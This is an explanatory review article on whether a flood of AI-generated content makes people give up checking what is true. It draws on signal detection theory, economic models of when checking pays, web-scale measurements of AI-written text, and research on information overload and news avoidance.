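# Does a flood of synthetic content make people stop checking what is true?

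## What checking is, and how it could fail

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that an AI system made wholly or mostly by itself, whether what it conveys is true or false. It has spread quickly since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and many writers fear that it does more than deceive people. The strong form of the claim is that people who constantly encounter fakes learn that they cannot tell what is real, conclude that trying is useless, give up on truth, and stop checking. Checking means any effort to find out whether a claim is true beyond reading it, such as searching, opening a source, or asking someone who knows. The supposed cause is saturation, which means that synthetic or unreliable items make up a large share of what a person encounters.

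### Where the claim comes from

The idea predates the technology. In her essay "Truth and Politics" (1967), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt asked what happens to people whose rulers consistently replace facts with lies. She expected them to lose their bearings, because people orient themselves partly by distinguishing true from false, and to become too cynical to believe even well-established facts. She did not expect them to end up believing the lies. Arendt was writing about lying organised by governments, whereas later versions of the claim mostly attribute the effect to the sheer volume of content, without an organiser.

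The best known of these is "reality apathy", a phrase associated with the technologist Aviv Ovadya. In *He Predicted The 2016 Fake News Crisis*, a BuzzFeed profile of Ovadya, Warzel (2018) listed it among the terms already in use for what AI-assisted fakery might bring. A friend of Ovadya's who worked in computer security explained the idea in a blog post, *the information apocalypse*: under a constant barrage of misinformation, people start to assume that anything they see is untrustworthy, give up on finding the truth, and stop following the news. In *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, Ovadya (2018) asked which harms civilisation more, "no one believing anything, or everyone believing lies".

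The friend was not convinced. Email users had dealt with deceptive bulk email since the 1990s, and Google had largely beaten it with filters that scored senders' reputations faster than spammers could manipulate the scores. Political news looked harder to filter because people shared stories that supported what they already believed and did not much mind whether the evidence was real. On that view, people would probably choose whichever version of reality they found comfortable and still want plenty of information within it.

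By 2020 the term's meaning had changed. *Digital Threats to Democracy* (Wehsener, 2020) defined reality apathy as the perception that making a positive impact on the world is too hard, which arises when an overload of negative and false content leaves people numb and indifferent. Much of what Wehsener describes is compassion fatigue over wars and famines, which accurate reporting can cause as easily as fakes can. But some of the experts Wehsener interviewed expected that citizens of democracies might give up sorting true content from false.

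Two recent works restate the claim. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, warns of "epistemic learned helplessness", a state in which people abandon truth-seeking because verification appears futile. The essayist Scott Alexander had earlier used the phrase for something more defensible, a refusal to be moved by arguments one cannot assess. Grey and Segerie add that verification tools may exist but cost more to use than most people will pay. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, describes two ways a society can fail, credulity and cynicism, and suggests that people may "rationally" come to discount digital evidence altogether.

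Neither work measures whether people check less. Ferrara's cases are about fraud, faked robocalls and forged documents, and some of them suggest that people check more. When AI-made expense receipts began to look real, firms moved from quick human inspection to automated detection and cross-checks against other records. Ferrara also predicts that people will rely more on authenticated channels for important information. In both examples checking takes more resources, which is a real harm, but people still do it.

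### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

"Giving up on truth" can mean at least four things: holding a false belief, distrusting everything, no longer caring, or checking less. These can occur separately. Suppose, for example, that people in a neighbourhood use their phones to share a video of brown floodwater pouring down the main street of a nearby town.

In the first case, the clip is fake. A woman who sees it searches for more, finds the same footage on three other sites, takes that as confirmation, and warns her friends to stay away. She has a false belief even though she checked, cares about the truth, and trusts the news about as much as she ever did.

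Now suppose the clip is genuine. A man whose mother lives in the town refuses to believe it, as he would have refused to believe a fake. He spends an hour looking, but he doubts the fire service's photographs and the regional broadcaster's report just as much. He has checked more than usual, yet he shows blanket distrust, which means doubting true and false items alike. He fails to gain a true belief, though he doesn't form the false belief that the street is dry. The liar's dividend, the benefit a guilty person gets from calling genuine evidence fake, depends on audiences like him.

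His neighbour looks the clip up because her husband asks her to, and she correctly tells him that it is real. She would have forwarded it for the spectacle even if it were fake. Her beliefs are accurate and she still trusts the broadcaster, but she is indifferent, meaning that she does not care whether the event happened.

The last viewer cares a good deal about whether the clip is true. He used to look up clips like this one, but he has decided that a search will only turn up more junk, so he waits for the evening bulletin instead. He checks less than he did, and whether that leaves him worse off depends almost entirely on how reliable the bulletin is.

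One outcome can lead to another. The strong claim requires that saturation cause distrust, that distrust make checking seem futile, and that this sense of futility make people stop checking. Each step needs its own evidence. A poll can measure falling trust in news, but distrust could lead people to search more or to search less, and only records of what they do can show which.

### Skeptics, cynics and the habit of belief

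Doubt can take the form of skepticism or cynicism, which have opposite effects on checking. Skeptics withhold belief until they have reasons for it but stay open to evidence, while cynics assume without inquiry that sources are self-serving or lying. The communication researchers Markov and Min treat what they call media cynicism as a distinct way of relating to the news, in which audiences uncritically ascribe selfish motives to journalists and rule out that professional values guide any of them.

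Skeptics and cynics differ most clearly when outlets contradict each other. Suppose one channel reports a flood and another reports that the street is dry. A skeptic considers who is reporting, what they stand to gain and how good their evidence looks, then gives more weight to the report that holds up better, and so has a reason to look further. A cynic treats one channel's lie as a sample of how all channels behave, so catching it makes the honest report less believable too, and the cynic sees no reason to look further. Ferrara uses "cynicism" to mean believing nothing, including true evidence. Strictly speaking, this is blanket distrust, which a person could reach either through an assumption about motives or by repeatedly failing to tell real footage from fake.

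In his 2014 truth-default theory, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people ordinarily believe what others tell them without considering that it might be false. They begin to doubt only when something prompts them to, such as an apparent motive to lie, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts, or a warning from someone else. Levine considers this habit sensible because most people are honest most of the time, and suspecting everyone would do more harm than occasionally being deceived.

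If that is right, checking normally begins when something interrupts belief, and it is unclear whether a flood of synthetic content would increase or reduce it. Recognising a fake interrupts belief, so checking might increase. But the interruptions might become so constant that they no longer single out anything to check. People could also start to disbelieve by default, which takes as little effort and involves as little inquiry as believing by default.

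### Telling doubt from discernment

A person can reject more fakes simply by rejecting more of everything, so a count of rejected fakes cannot show whether their judgement has improved. Accepting a false item and rejecting a true one are separate errors, and professional fact-checkers now spend a good deal of time preventing the second. Since BBC Verify, the BBC's verification team, announced a new focus on AI-generated content, its fact checks have split roughly evenly between debunking fakes and confirming that material is real, according to the British magazine Prospect.

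Researchers therefore measure two quantities. Discernment is how well a person tells true items from false ones. Response bias is a general leaning towards calling items true or calling them false, whatever the person's discernment. The standard way to separate them comes from signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar. Let H be the share of true items that a person accepts as true, and F the share of false items that the same person accepts. The theory supposes that every item leaves an impression of genuineness, stronger or weaker, and that the person accepts whatever exceeds some threshold. True items leave stronger impressions on average, but the bell curves for true and false items overlap. Write z for the function that turns a share into a distance on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.7) ≈ 0.52 and z(0.15) ≈ −1.04. Then:

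d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first formula gives d′, the distance between the two curves, which measures discernment. A person who guesses has a d′ of 0. The second formula gives c, the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. A c of 0 means no leaning, a positive c means a leaning towards "false", and a negative c means a leaning towards "true", which is what the truth default should produce.

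Someone might accept 70% of true items and 30% of false ones. Months later, after seeing many stories about deepfakes, the same person might accept 50% of true items and 15% of false ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True items accepted (H) | 70% | 50% |
| False items accepted (F) | 30% | 15% |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Response bias (c) | 0 | 0.52 |
| Correct judgements if 90% of items are true | 70% | 53.5% |
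| Correct judgements if 50% of items are true | 70% | 67.5% |
| Correct judgements if 20% of items are true | 70% | 78% |

The person now falls for half as many fakes, but also rejects true items they used to accept, equal to a fifth of all the true items. d′ has hardly moved, so the person has become more doubtful but no better at telling true from false. The organizers of a media-literacy campaign might still count the drop in fakes believed as a success.

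Whether this extra doubt is a mistake depends on how many of the items are true. It does a lot of harm when nine in ten are true, but helps when only two in ten are. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the new threshold is about right when some 63% of items are false. So Ferrara's "rationally" is defensible, but only for a person who really does see that much false content.

These measures can also miss a decline in checking, because they usually describe judgements made from the item alone. A search or a phone call brings in evidence that the item does not contain, so someone who has stopped checking could score the same as before in an experiment that forbids searching and still do worse at home.

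### How much synthetic content there is

The most careful count of synthetic content so far is of text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran two AI detectors over a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They estimated how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing by using pages from before 2022, when machine-written text was rare, and how often they miss machine text by using collections of known machine text. After correction for both errors, about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or revised. That share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The 24% includes pages where a model only edited human writing, so the share with text written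 by a model is lower, by an unknown amount.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found a much smaller share, with significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% for pages in English only. Both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram, but Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for the pages it missed. They also seem to have used a stricter threshold, since they flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, whereas the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 in Visokay and colleagues' study. The 10% is probably an underestimate, though it is hard to say by how much.

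Many web pages are also too old to have been written by a chatbot. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third. That figure may not hold for all pages from that period, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center acknowledges in its notes on method that those pages are not a random subset.

These totals count a page once whether a million people read it or nobody does, so they don't show how much of what people see is machine-written. Machine-written text is also most common on the least-linked sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by PageRank, a score that can be read as the share of time a person following links at random would spend on each site. On the most central sites, a few hundred platforms and institutions such as the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6% of pages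 contained AI text. On the least central, mostly small businesses and personal sites, 27.5% did. Averaged over the whole period, the most central sites held 4.2% of the pages and 30.2% of the random visitor's time, while the least central held 38% of the pages and 21.3% of the time. The share of pages with AI text was 5.8% on government sites and averaged 29.5% on .com sites. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly in small local outlets.

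A reader who keeps to well-known sites therefore probably meets less synthetic text than the 24% suggests. But people do not follow links at random, and these counts leave out images, video and most of what circulates inside social media apps, where a flood clip would travel. A feed that ranks posts by engagement could show people a larger or smaller share of synthetic content than users upload. The counts also do not separate true from false, so the 24% includes an accurate bus timetable that a chatbot tidied up but not a hoax that a person typed by hand.

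## When checking is worth the effort: what theory predicts

Whether people should check an item depends on how much synthetic content they meet, how likely the item is to be true, how much is at stake, and how much effort a check takes. Economists model this as a choice, and even in the simplest version, more fakes do not always lead to less checking.

### Ignore, trust or check

The economist Wolfgang Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models scholars who face a glut of AI-written papers, but the same choice arises with anything a person might act on. A reader can ignore an item, trust it and act on it, or check it and act only if it proves true. Let ρ be the chance, as the reader sees it, that the item is true. Acting on a true item brings a gain V, acting on a false one brings a loss D, and a check costs c. The average payoffs are:

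Ignore: 0

Trust: ρV − (1 − ρ)D

Check: ρV − c

A reader who checks never suffers the loss D but pays c every time. Checking beats ignoring when ρV is greater than c, and it beats trusting when (1 − ρ)D is greater than c. It is therefore the best choice only when

c/V < ρ < 1 − c/D

Suppose a driver sees a clip of floodwater on her usual road. If the flood is real, taking another route saves her ten minutes (V = 10). If the clip is fake, the detour wastes ten minutes (D = 10). She can find out which by phoning a friend who lives there, which takes two minutes (c = 2). She should phone when the chance that the flood is real is between 0.2 and 0.8.

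| Chance the clip is true (ρ) | Ignore | Trust | Check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 8 | 7 | Trust |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Check |
| 0.1 | 0 | −8 | −1 | Ignore |

If the call took five minutes, the two limits would meet at 0.5 and she would never have a reason to phone. In general, the range in which checking is worthwhile disappears when c reaches VD/(V + D).

Suppose the share of fakes among such clips rises while everything else stays the same. When one clip in twenty is fake, she trusts them all. She starts phoning once more than a fifth are fake, and stops again once more than four-fifths are, because a call would usually confirm that the clip was worthless. A moderate rise in fakes should therefore increase checking, and a large one should end it. The theory also predicts that people won't check very reliable content, which is a concern when they review AI output for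 rare errors.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends as much on the stakes as on how common fakes are. If the clip showed a celebrity's new haircut, V and D might each be one minute, and a two-minute check would not be worthwhile at any value of ρ. If a needless detour would make the driver miss a flight, D might be 100 minutes, and she should phone unless she is at least 98% sure that the clip is real. For most of what people scroll past, the stakes are closer to those of the haircut clip. People did not check such content before 2022 either, and apathy about truth had little to do with it.

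ρ usually varies between sources in a feed. Suppose half the flood clips come from the regional broadcaster, for which the driver puts ρ at 0.95, and half come from strangers, for whom she puts it at 0.5. She trusts the broadcaster and checks the strangers. If fakes then lower ρ for the strangers to 0.1 while the broadcaster's stays at 0.95, she stops checking altogether, although just over half of all the clips are still true. If she couldn't tell the sources apart, she would check every clip. The effect of saturation therefore depends on the overall share of fakes, which sources they come from, and how well people can recognise a source.

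### More fakes, or more of everything

Kuhle varies the cost of writing and holds the share of false papers fixed. As AI lowers this cost, authors produce more papers, while readers' time for checking stays the same. Each check then uses time that could have gone to another paper worth checking, so the effective cost c rises and the range in which readers check narrows from both sides. With V and D at 10, raising c from 2 to 4 shrinks the range from 0.2–0.8 to 0.4–0.6. At c = 2, readers check authors whose papers they think are 30% or 70% likely to be correct. At c = 4, they ignore the author at 30% and trust the one at 70% without checking. As the cost of writing approaches zero, readers still check the same number of papers, but the share they check falls towards zero and they decide what to use by reputation alone.

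A rise in volume would therefore change readers' behavior differently from a rise in falsehood. As ρ falls, readers move from trusting to checking to ignoring. As c rises, they also start to trust well-known sources blindly. In a survey, a person overwhelmed by volume might appear loyal to a few familiar sources, which is nearly the opposite of distrusting everything.

Some evidence suggests that people do fall back on reputation. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which referees judged the same economics paper under different names. When a Nobel laureate was the only named author, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when no author was named and 65% when only the laureate's junior colleague was named. Reputation evidently sways even people whose task is to check, but the experiment doesn't show what effect a heavier workload would have.

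The argument only partly applies to social media. Scholars need to use some of the literature in their field, but someone scrolling through clips can ignore most of them without losing anything, so a thousand extra clips need not make it harder to check the one about her own road. Reputations are also easier to fake on a platform where anyone can copy a broadcaster's logo. The process can also reverse if AI reduces the time needed for checking faster than it reduces the effort of writing. The range then widens, and readers go back to checking both unknown and established authors.

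### Willing but out of time

People can check a smaller share of what they see without becoming less willing to check. In *Epistemic Throughput*, Lei You (2026) studies decision-makers who can glance at more items than they have time to examine. Someone with time for ten checks a day examines 10% of 100 doubtful items but only 1% of 1,000. If a study measured only this share, checking would appear to fall by 90%, even though the person still made ten checks a day.

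How much those ten checks achieve depends on how well the person chooses them. Call p the share of items that are worth examining, and J the information, in bits, that a glance gives about whether an item is worth examining. Lei You proves a limit on what the checks can yield. In simplified form, the share of examined items that turn out to have been worth it is at most about

p + 0.59√(JK/B)

If p = 5% and J = 0.001 bits, which is a very poor glance, the limit with ten checks is 11% when there are 100 items to choose from and 24% when there are 1,000. The limit rises because even a poor glance can be enough to find a few promising items among many.

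That improvement depends on the larger pile having the same share of good items as the smaller one. If the extra 900 items are all junk, p drops to 0.5%, an equally sharp glance gives about a tenth as much information per item, and the limit falls to between 6% and 7%. The improvement also shrinks if few items stand out sharply from the rest. If the scores people assign at a glance follow a bell curve, for example, the benefit of a bigger pile grows only with the logarithm of its size. The model also assumes that nobody is trying to fool people who glance at the items, but people who make fakes usually are.

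### When other people check, or don't

A driver who phones a friend depends on somebody else having looked at the road. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, build in this dependence by assuming that checking pays more when the people one listens to also check. Each person chooses an amount of effort, a. If everyone is alike, the effort that suits each person, given what the others do, is

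a = (θ − λμq)/(k − φα)

Here θ is the value of being accurate, k is how quickly additional effort becomes more burdensome, and φα is how much other people's effort adds to the value of one's own. The variable μ is the share of information that comes from AI, q is how distorted that information is, and λ is how strongly distorted AI content discourages checking. With k = 2 and φα = 1, reducing the numerator by 0.2 lowers everyone's effort by 0.2. If people did not influence each other (φα = 0), the same reduction would lower it by only 0.1.

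Bos and Bosi assume that AI content reduces checking, so their results are not evidence that it does. They subtract λμq from the value of effort because, they argue, checking takes longer or is less reliably useful when more of the environment is distorted. That is plausible, but in the driver's case more distortion at first made a check more valuable. They show that a decline in checking, whatever started it, would spread through a network and end up larger than the original cause alone would have made it, and that a recovery would spread in the same way.

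Other people's checking could also make a reader's own unnecessary. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) treats checking as a public good. Each check makes the signals of quality that everyone relies on a little clearer, but the person who checks puts in all the effort, so people check less than would be best for everyone. If other people weed out enough fakes to lift ρ above 0.8, the driver stops phoning.

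Evidence is needed to settle whether people imitate their friends' checking or leave it to them. Imitation would turn a small discouragement into a large one, while reliance on others would soften it, because when a few people stopped checking, the rest would have more reason to continue. Zhang and Zhang also suggest that lasting pollution could push a society into a trap of low trust. In their equation, however, trust settles at a single level for any given level of pollution, and it recovers once pollution falls. For a trap to exist, low trust would also have to keep pollution high.

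### How outlets and propagandists adjust

People who produce content also respond to saturation. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) assume that readers want accurate reports and prefer outlets with less error. Generative AI adds error to every outlet, but a trustworthy outlet can keep some of it out by verifying what it publishes. Suppose the error, measured as a variance, is 2 at one outlet and 3 at another, and AI adds 1 to the first and 4 to the second. The first outlet has become less accurate, so readers are right to trust it less. But its advantage in accuracy over the second has grown from 1 to 4, so they have more reason to read it.

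Demand for an outlet can therefore rise while trust in it falls, and a field experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found both effects. In Campante and colleagues' model, when outlets can choose how much to spend on verification, the better ones spend more as misinformation rises, and they can charge higher prices. This prediction fails if good outlets are no better than bad ones at keeping out AI errors. In that case, every outlet gets worse by the same amount, and demand for quality falls.

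The implications for checking are less clear. The driver who opens the broadcaster's website to confirm a clip is checking it, but another driver might give up on clips and read the website every morning without checking anything. The broadcaster's visitor numbers don't distinguish between the two.

Propagandists face a different problem, because they need people to believe them. The political scientist Carlo Horz modelled this problem in a 2021 paper, after describing the idea in the Comparative Politics Newsletter (2018). In his model, a citizen receives a message that mixes real information with uninformative rhetoric. Thinking critically takes effort, but more effort makes the citizen more likely to see past the rhetoric. Accepting a wild exaggeration does more damage than accepting a mild one, so the citizen thinks harder when the rhetoric is further from the facts. Propagandists who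 understand this exaggerate only moderately.

Horz also considers how repression and crises change the effort people make. Under repression, people must obey whatever the truth is, so they gain little by working it out, and propaganda can become more extreme. In a crisis, mistakes do more harm, so people think harder and propagandists tone down their rhetoric. Similarly, in the driver's choice, repression lowers V and D, and a crisis raises them.

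Critical thinking in this sense is narrower than checking, since the citizen only reconsiders information already at hand. If the result carries over, lurid fakes should prompt more checking and plausible ones should prompt little, which fits Levine's view that people believe by default until something looks wrong. The result is less reassuring about content made for advertising revenue. Its makers earn as much from a doubter's click as from a believer's, so they have less reason to tone it down than a propagandist does.

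Public behaviour can also be a poor guide to what people believe. *Propaganda and credulity* (Little, 2017) models citizens who want to support a government that performs well but also want to act as others do. Some believe the government's inflated claims. The rest know better, but go along partly because they expect the believers to. If a quarter of citizens are completely credulous and everyone puts three-quarters of the weight on fitting in, the informed citizens act as if about 43% of the exaggeration were true, though they believe none of it. Someone who repeats an official story in public may therefore have checked it and found it false.

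### When ignoring an argument is sensible

In the cases discussed so far, checking works. If it doesn't, giving up on it is reasonable, as Scott Alexander argued in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). The essay opens with a friend in business who complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of accepting the conclusion of any valid argument. Alexander took the applicants' side. As a young reader of pseudohistory, Alexander had found Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient chronology obviously right, then the rebuttals obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals just as persuasive. Science 2.0's *On Applied Epistemic Helplessness* concludes that most people should stay with the mainstream experts, because they find good and bad history about equally convincing.

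The logic is that of Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that a claim is true after one has heard a convincing argument for it:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a true claim's argument convinces ÷ chance that a false claim's argument convinces)

If arguments for true claims and arguments for false claims each convince a reader 80% of the time, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change, so a reader who spends an evening on the book learns nothing about whether its claim is true.

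The same point appears in the model of ignoring, trusting and checking once checks can fail. Kuhle lets a check catch a false item only with probability η, which changes its payoff to

ρV − (1 − ρ)(1 − η)D − c

When η is 0, checking gives the same result as trusting but takes more effort, so nobody should check, however little effort it takes. At any value of ρ, the driver's two-minute call is not worth making if it would catch fewer than 40% of fakes. Even a free and effortless tool would give no reason to check to someone who is right to think that it doesn't work.

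Alexander's argument is sound for one kind of check, weighing the plausibility of an argument in an unfamiliar field. That is too narrow to support the strong claim about synthetic content. A driver who cannot tell whether images of floodwater are real or generated can still phone a friend. Alexander's advice to follow the experts also does not mean giving up on truth, since finding out what they think is a form of checking. It replaces a useless check with a better one, but it works only while people can tell who the experts are, so fabricated specialists and journals would weaken it too.

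Deference has other drawbacks. A reader who always sides with the consensus will miss the occasions when it is wrong, and some people will apply the rule selectively, declining to assess only the arguments that threaten their beliefs. The more serious danger arises because people estimate η, like ρ, from experience. In the animal experiments that gave learned helplessness its name, dogs that had been unable to stop electric shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. A person who has concluded that searching turns up only junk stops searching, so they cannot discover that search has improved or that their conclusion was always wrong. This is the most plausible version of the fear that Grey and Segerie describe, and it differs from Alexander's because the belief that searching is futile can be false.

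### What the evidence has to decide

These mechanisms predict different things about how many items people check and about what else they do.

| What saturation changes | Number of items checked | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes go from rare to fairly common | Rises | People trust less without checking |
| Fakes go from fairly common to nearly universal | Falls | People ignore most items |
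| Volume outgrows the time available | Stays level, while the share falls | People trust familiar sources unchecked and ignore strangers |
| People come to believe that checks fail | Falls | People leave even cheap checks unused |
| Good outlets worsen more slowly than others | Could rise or fall | Trust in good outlets falls while their readership grows |

Checking could rise as people go from seeing few fakes to seeing some, then fall as they go from some to very many, so two studies covering different ranges could find opposite effects and both be correct. Surveys of trust cannot show which row is right, because trust could fall in most of them. Researchers need to measure both the number of checks and the share of items checked, among people whose feeds differ widely in how much is false.

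Changing the time and effort a check takes would be even more informative. If people who have stopped checking start again when a check takes ten seconds instead of ten minutes, they were short of time or thought checking took too much effort. If they care about the answer, have the ten seconds, and still don't check, they probably think checking is futile, as the strong claim supposes.

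## What research on information overload found

People who are short of time may check less even if they still care what is true. Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, gave a reason in 1971: "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so the more of it there is, the more carefully people have to choose where to look. Simon added that a new computer or department reduces the information load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it sends out.

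Information overload means receiving more information than one can process in the time available. If people check less, overload might explain it at least as well as despair does.

### How overload might reduce checking

In 2004 Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis reviewed research on overload from organisation science, accounting, marketing and information systems. They described an upside-down U, in which people's decisions improve as they receive more information, up to a point, and then get worse. A couple buying a house will probably choose better with a floor plan and a surveyor's report than with the price alone. If they receive 400 pages the night before they must bid, they may miss the page about subsidence and choose worse than with just those two documents. The peak depends on the person, the time available and how well organised the information is, so there is no fixed number of pages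 or posts that is too many.

The curve describes how well people make decisions, not whether they check claims. It also mostly concerns information relevant to a single decision, whereas a feed contains hundreds of unrelated claims, few of which require any decision. Concluding that overload reduces checking requires knowing how overloaded people respond.

*Too much social media?* includes fatigue among the expected results when people receive more information than they can process, and a tired person may skip checks even on claims that matter to them. People might also rely on quick cues, such as a familiar logo or the number of people who have shared a post. Or they might reduce what reaches them by filtering their feeds or avoiding the news. Someone who mutes 50 unreliable accounts will probably check fewer items, but may check a larger proportion of the doubtful ones that still arrive.

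Checking can itself tire people. *Why Are You Running Away From Social Media?*, a study based on interviews and observation, describes young people in China who could not find what they wanted because platforms pushed so much other content at them. It adds that some users with weak media skills need a long time to sort through it all. A survey would record these users as overloaded, even though they put more effort into sorting than others do.

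### Judging in a hurry

Time pressure is easier to reproduce in an experiment than months of saturation. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, participants judged 72.7% of headlines correctly without time pressure and 69.6% with it. Discernment, estimated with signal detection theory, fell from 1.44 to 1.17, while response bias did not change.

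A longer experiment had a similar result. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, participants read three headlines a day for two weeks and rated how likely each was to be accurate on a five-point scale. The experiment randomly varied whether a headline contained misinformation and whether the participant had a time limit. Without a limit, participants rated true headlines 1.09 points higher than false ones. With a limit, the gap was about a quarter smaller, mostly because ratings of false headlines rose by about 0.2 points. Ratings of true headlines hardly changed.

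Time pressure made participants worse at telling true from false without making them more doubtful. This is nearly the opposite of the earlier example, where seeing many stories about deepfakes raised a person's doubt but left their discernment unchanged. If lack of time led to blanket distrust, participants should have leaned towards "false", but they didn't in either experiment. However, a brief time limit only weakly imitates living with overload, and both results are about how people judge a headline, not whether they look any further.

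In the preregistered experiments of *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, people judged news more accurately when they had the full article instead of only the headline and opening lines. Information about the source also helped. If overload keeps people from opening articles, it therefore makes their judgments somewhat less accurate. But encouraging people to search online made them more likely to believe both true and false stories, so skipping a search does not always make their judgments worse.

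### Fatigue and news avoidance

News avoidance is the response to overload that surveys record most often. The better studies follow the same people over time. Gurr and Metag (2021, *Examining Avoidance of Ongoing Political Issues in the News*) surveyed people in Switzerland up to three times between April and June 2019, when Brexit was constantly in the news. Their main analysis covers 796 people and compares each person only with themselves at other times, so lasting differences between people, such as education or a general dislike of politics, cannot explain the result.

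When a person's fatigue with Brexit rose by one point on a five-point scale, their tendency to skip Brexit stories rose by 0.28 points, also on a five-point scale. Their tendency to stop reading or paying attention partway through rose by 0.21 points. Gurr and Metag found no significant rise in avoiding conversations about Brexit, but the estimate was 0.105 with a standard error of 0.071, so the true effect could plausibly be zero or as large as the effect on stopping partway through. People who are sick of the coverage may still be willing to check a story by asking someone who knows, but this result doesn't establish that.

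These effects are modest. Fatigue, interest and the other measured attitudes together explained 4.6% of the changes over time in how much a person skipped Brexit stories, and 1.7% of the changes in how much they tuned out while reading. Gurr and Metag measured fatigue and avoidance in the same surveys, so they could not tell which came first.

The fatigue score combines nine questions, of which four are about overload, two are about annoyance and anger, and three, scored in reverse, are about interest in following the issue. Someone whose answers to the interest questions each fell by one point would score a third of a point higher on fatigue, even if they had received no more articles than before. Average fatigue barely changed across the three surveys (2.71, 2.70 and 2.71), despite two months of heavy coverage. The people who dropped out after the first survey were more fatigued to begin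 with, which may have hidden a rise.

Overload can lead people to filter news as well as avoid it. Wu-Ouyang, Lu and Chen (2025), in *News avoidance or curation?*, surveyed 834 Facebook users twice. People who used more news were more afraid of missing out, and those with more of this fear tended to feel more overloaded. People who felt more overloaded tended both to avoid news more and to do more to curate it, by shaping what appeared in their feeds. The pattern held only for people who at least sometimes discussed issues with others who disagreed with them. Many of these overloaded users apparently wanted to keep up with the news, so they were probably not indifferent to it.

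### How many people avoid the news

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 annual survey, which covered 48 markets, 40% of people said they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017 and level with the record set in 2024 (*Overview and key findings*, 2025). In the 2024 survey, 39% said they felt "worn out" by the amount of news, up from 28% in 2019 (Press Gazette, *News avoidance at record levels*).

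Synthetic content can explain little of the rise in avoidance. Avoidance had already reached 38% in the institute's survey in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, so nine of the eleven points came earlier. The amount of information available doesn't seem to explain the differences between countries either. The figure is 63% in Bulgaria and 11% in Japan, where information is plentiful.

The reasons people give for avoiding news are mostly about its content. Singh (2026), in *Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide?*, summarises the 2025 survey's answers: 39% cited the effect on their mood, 31% the amount of news, 30% coverage of war and conflict, and 29% coverage of politics. Accurate reporting of a war could drive people away for any of these reasons except the amount of news, and a flood of true stories could drive them away for that one.

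The same survey shows little sign that people are giving up on every source. Trust in news had held at 40% for three years, while the share of web pages containing AI text was growing fast. When asked where they would first go to check something they suspected was false, 38% of respondents named a news outlet they trusted, 35% an official source and 33% a search engine. These answers only describe what people intend to do, and some of them may never check anything. Still, the answers fit better with the theory that people short of time turn to familiar sources than with the theory that people stop believing anyone.

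### Sharing without checking

Researchers have also studied whether overload makes people share things without checking them. *Perceived Information Overload and Unverified Information Sharing on WeChat*, a study of the Chinese messaging app during the pandemic, treats anxiety as a link between feeling overloaded and sharing unverified information. It distinguishes this from sharing misinformation, because unverified information may well be true.

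That distinction limits what research on misinformation alone can show. *Examining the association between social media fatigue, cognitive ability, narcissism and misinformation* studied whether tired users in eight countries share more misinformation. Even a strong association would not show whether those users had checked less, had checked and been fooled, or had spent more hours online, which would both expose them to more false posts and make them more tired.

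The best-known claim about overload and bad information comes from a 2017 paper that its authors later retracted. In *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information*, Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues simulated a social network in which each post carries an idea with a fixed quality score. At each step, a user either posts something new, with probability μ, or reshares one of the latest α posts in their feed. When resharing, users favour quality, choosing each post with probability proportional to its score. A higher μ means a heavier flow of new content, and a higher α means that users look through more of their feed.

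Users who prefer good posts can still end up sharing mostly poor ones. Suppose a good post is three times as likely to be chosen as a poor one. If half of the ten posts a user looks at are good, the user shares a good one 75% of the time. If only one of the ten is good, the share falls to 25%, even though the user's judgement has not changed. In the simulations, the link between quality and popularity weakened as μ rose or α fell.

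*Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in June 2017. The paper concluded that under realistic conditions, low-quality information was just as likely to go viral as high-quality information. Dozens of news outlets covered it, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Viral Study About Fake News Was Just Retracted*. The authors then found a software bug and a discrepancy in their modelling, and reported both to the journal. The journal deliberated for almost a year, according to *Widely cited study of fake news retracted by researchers* (2019), and retracted the paper in January 2019.

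Filippo Menczer and his co-authors on the retracted study no longer claim that limited attention alone can explain why falsehoods spread. Menczer told Rolling Stone that short attention spans are only one of many factors. A weaker claim survived the retraction. In an editor's note added to Akpan (2017), in *Study retracted*, PBS reported that the more overwhelmed people are, the more likely they are to share low-quality information, even when better information reaches their feeds.

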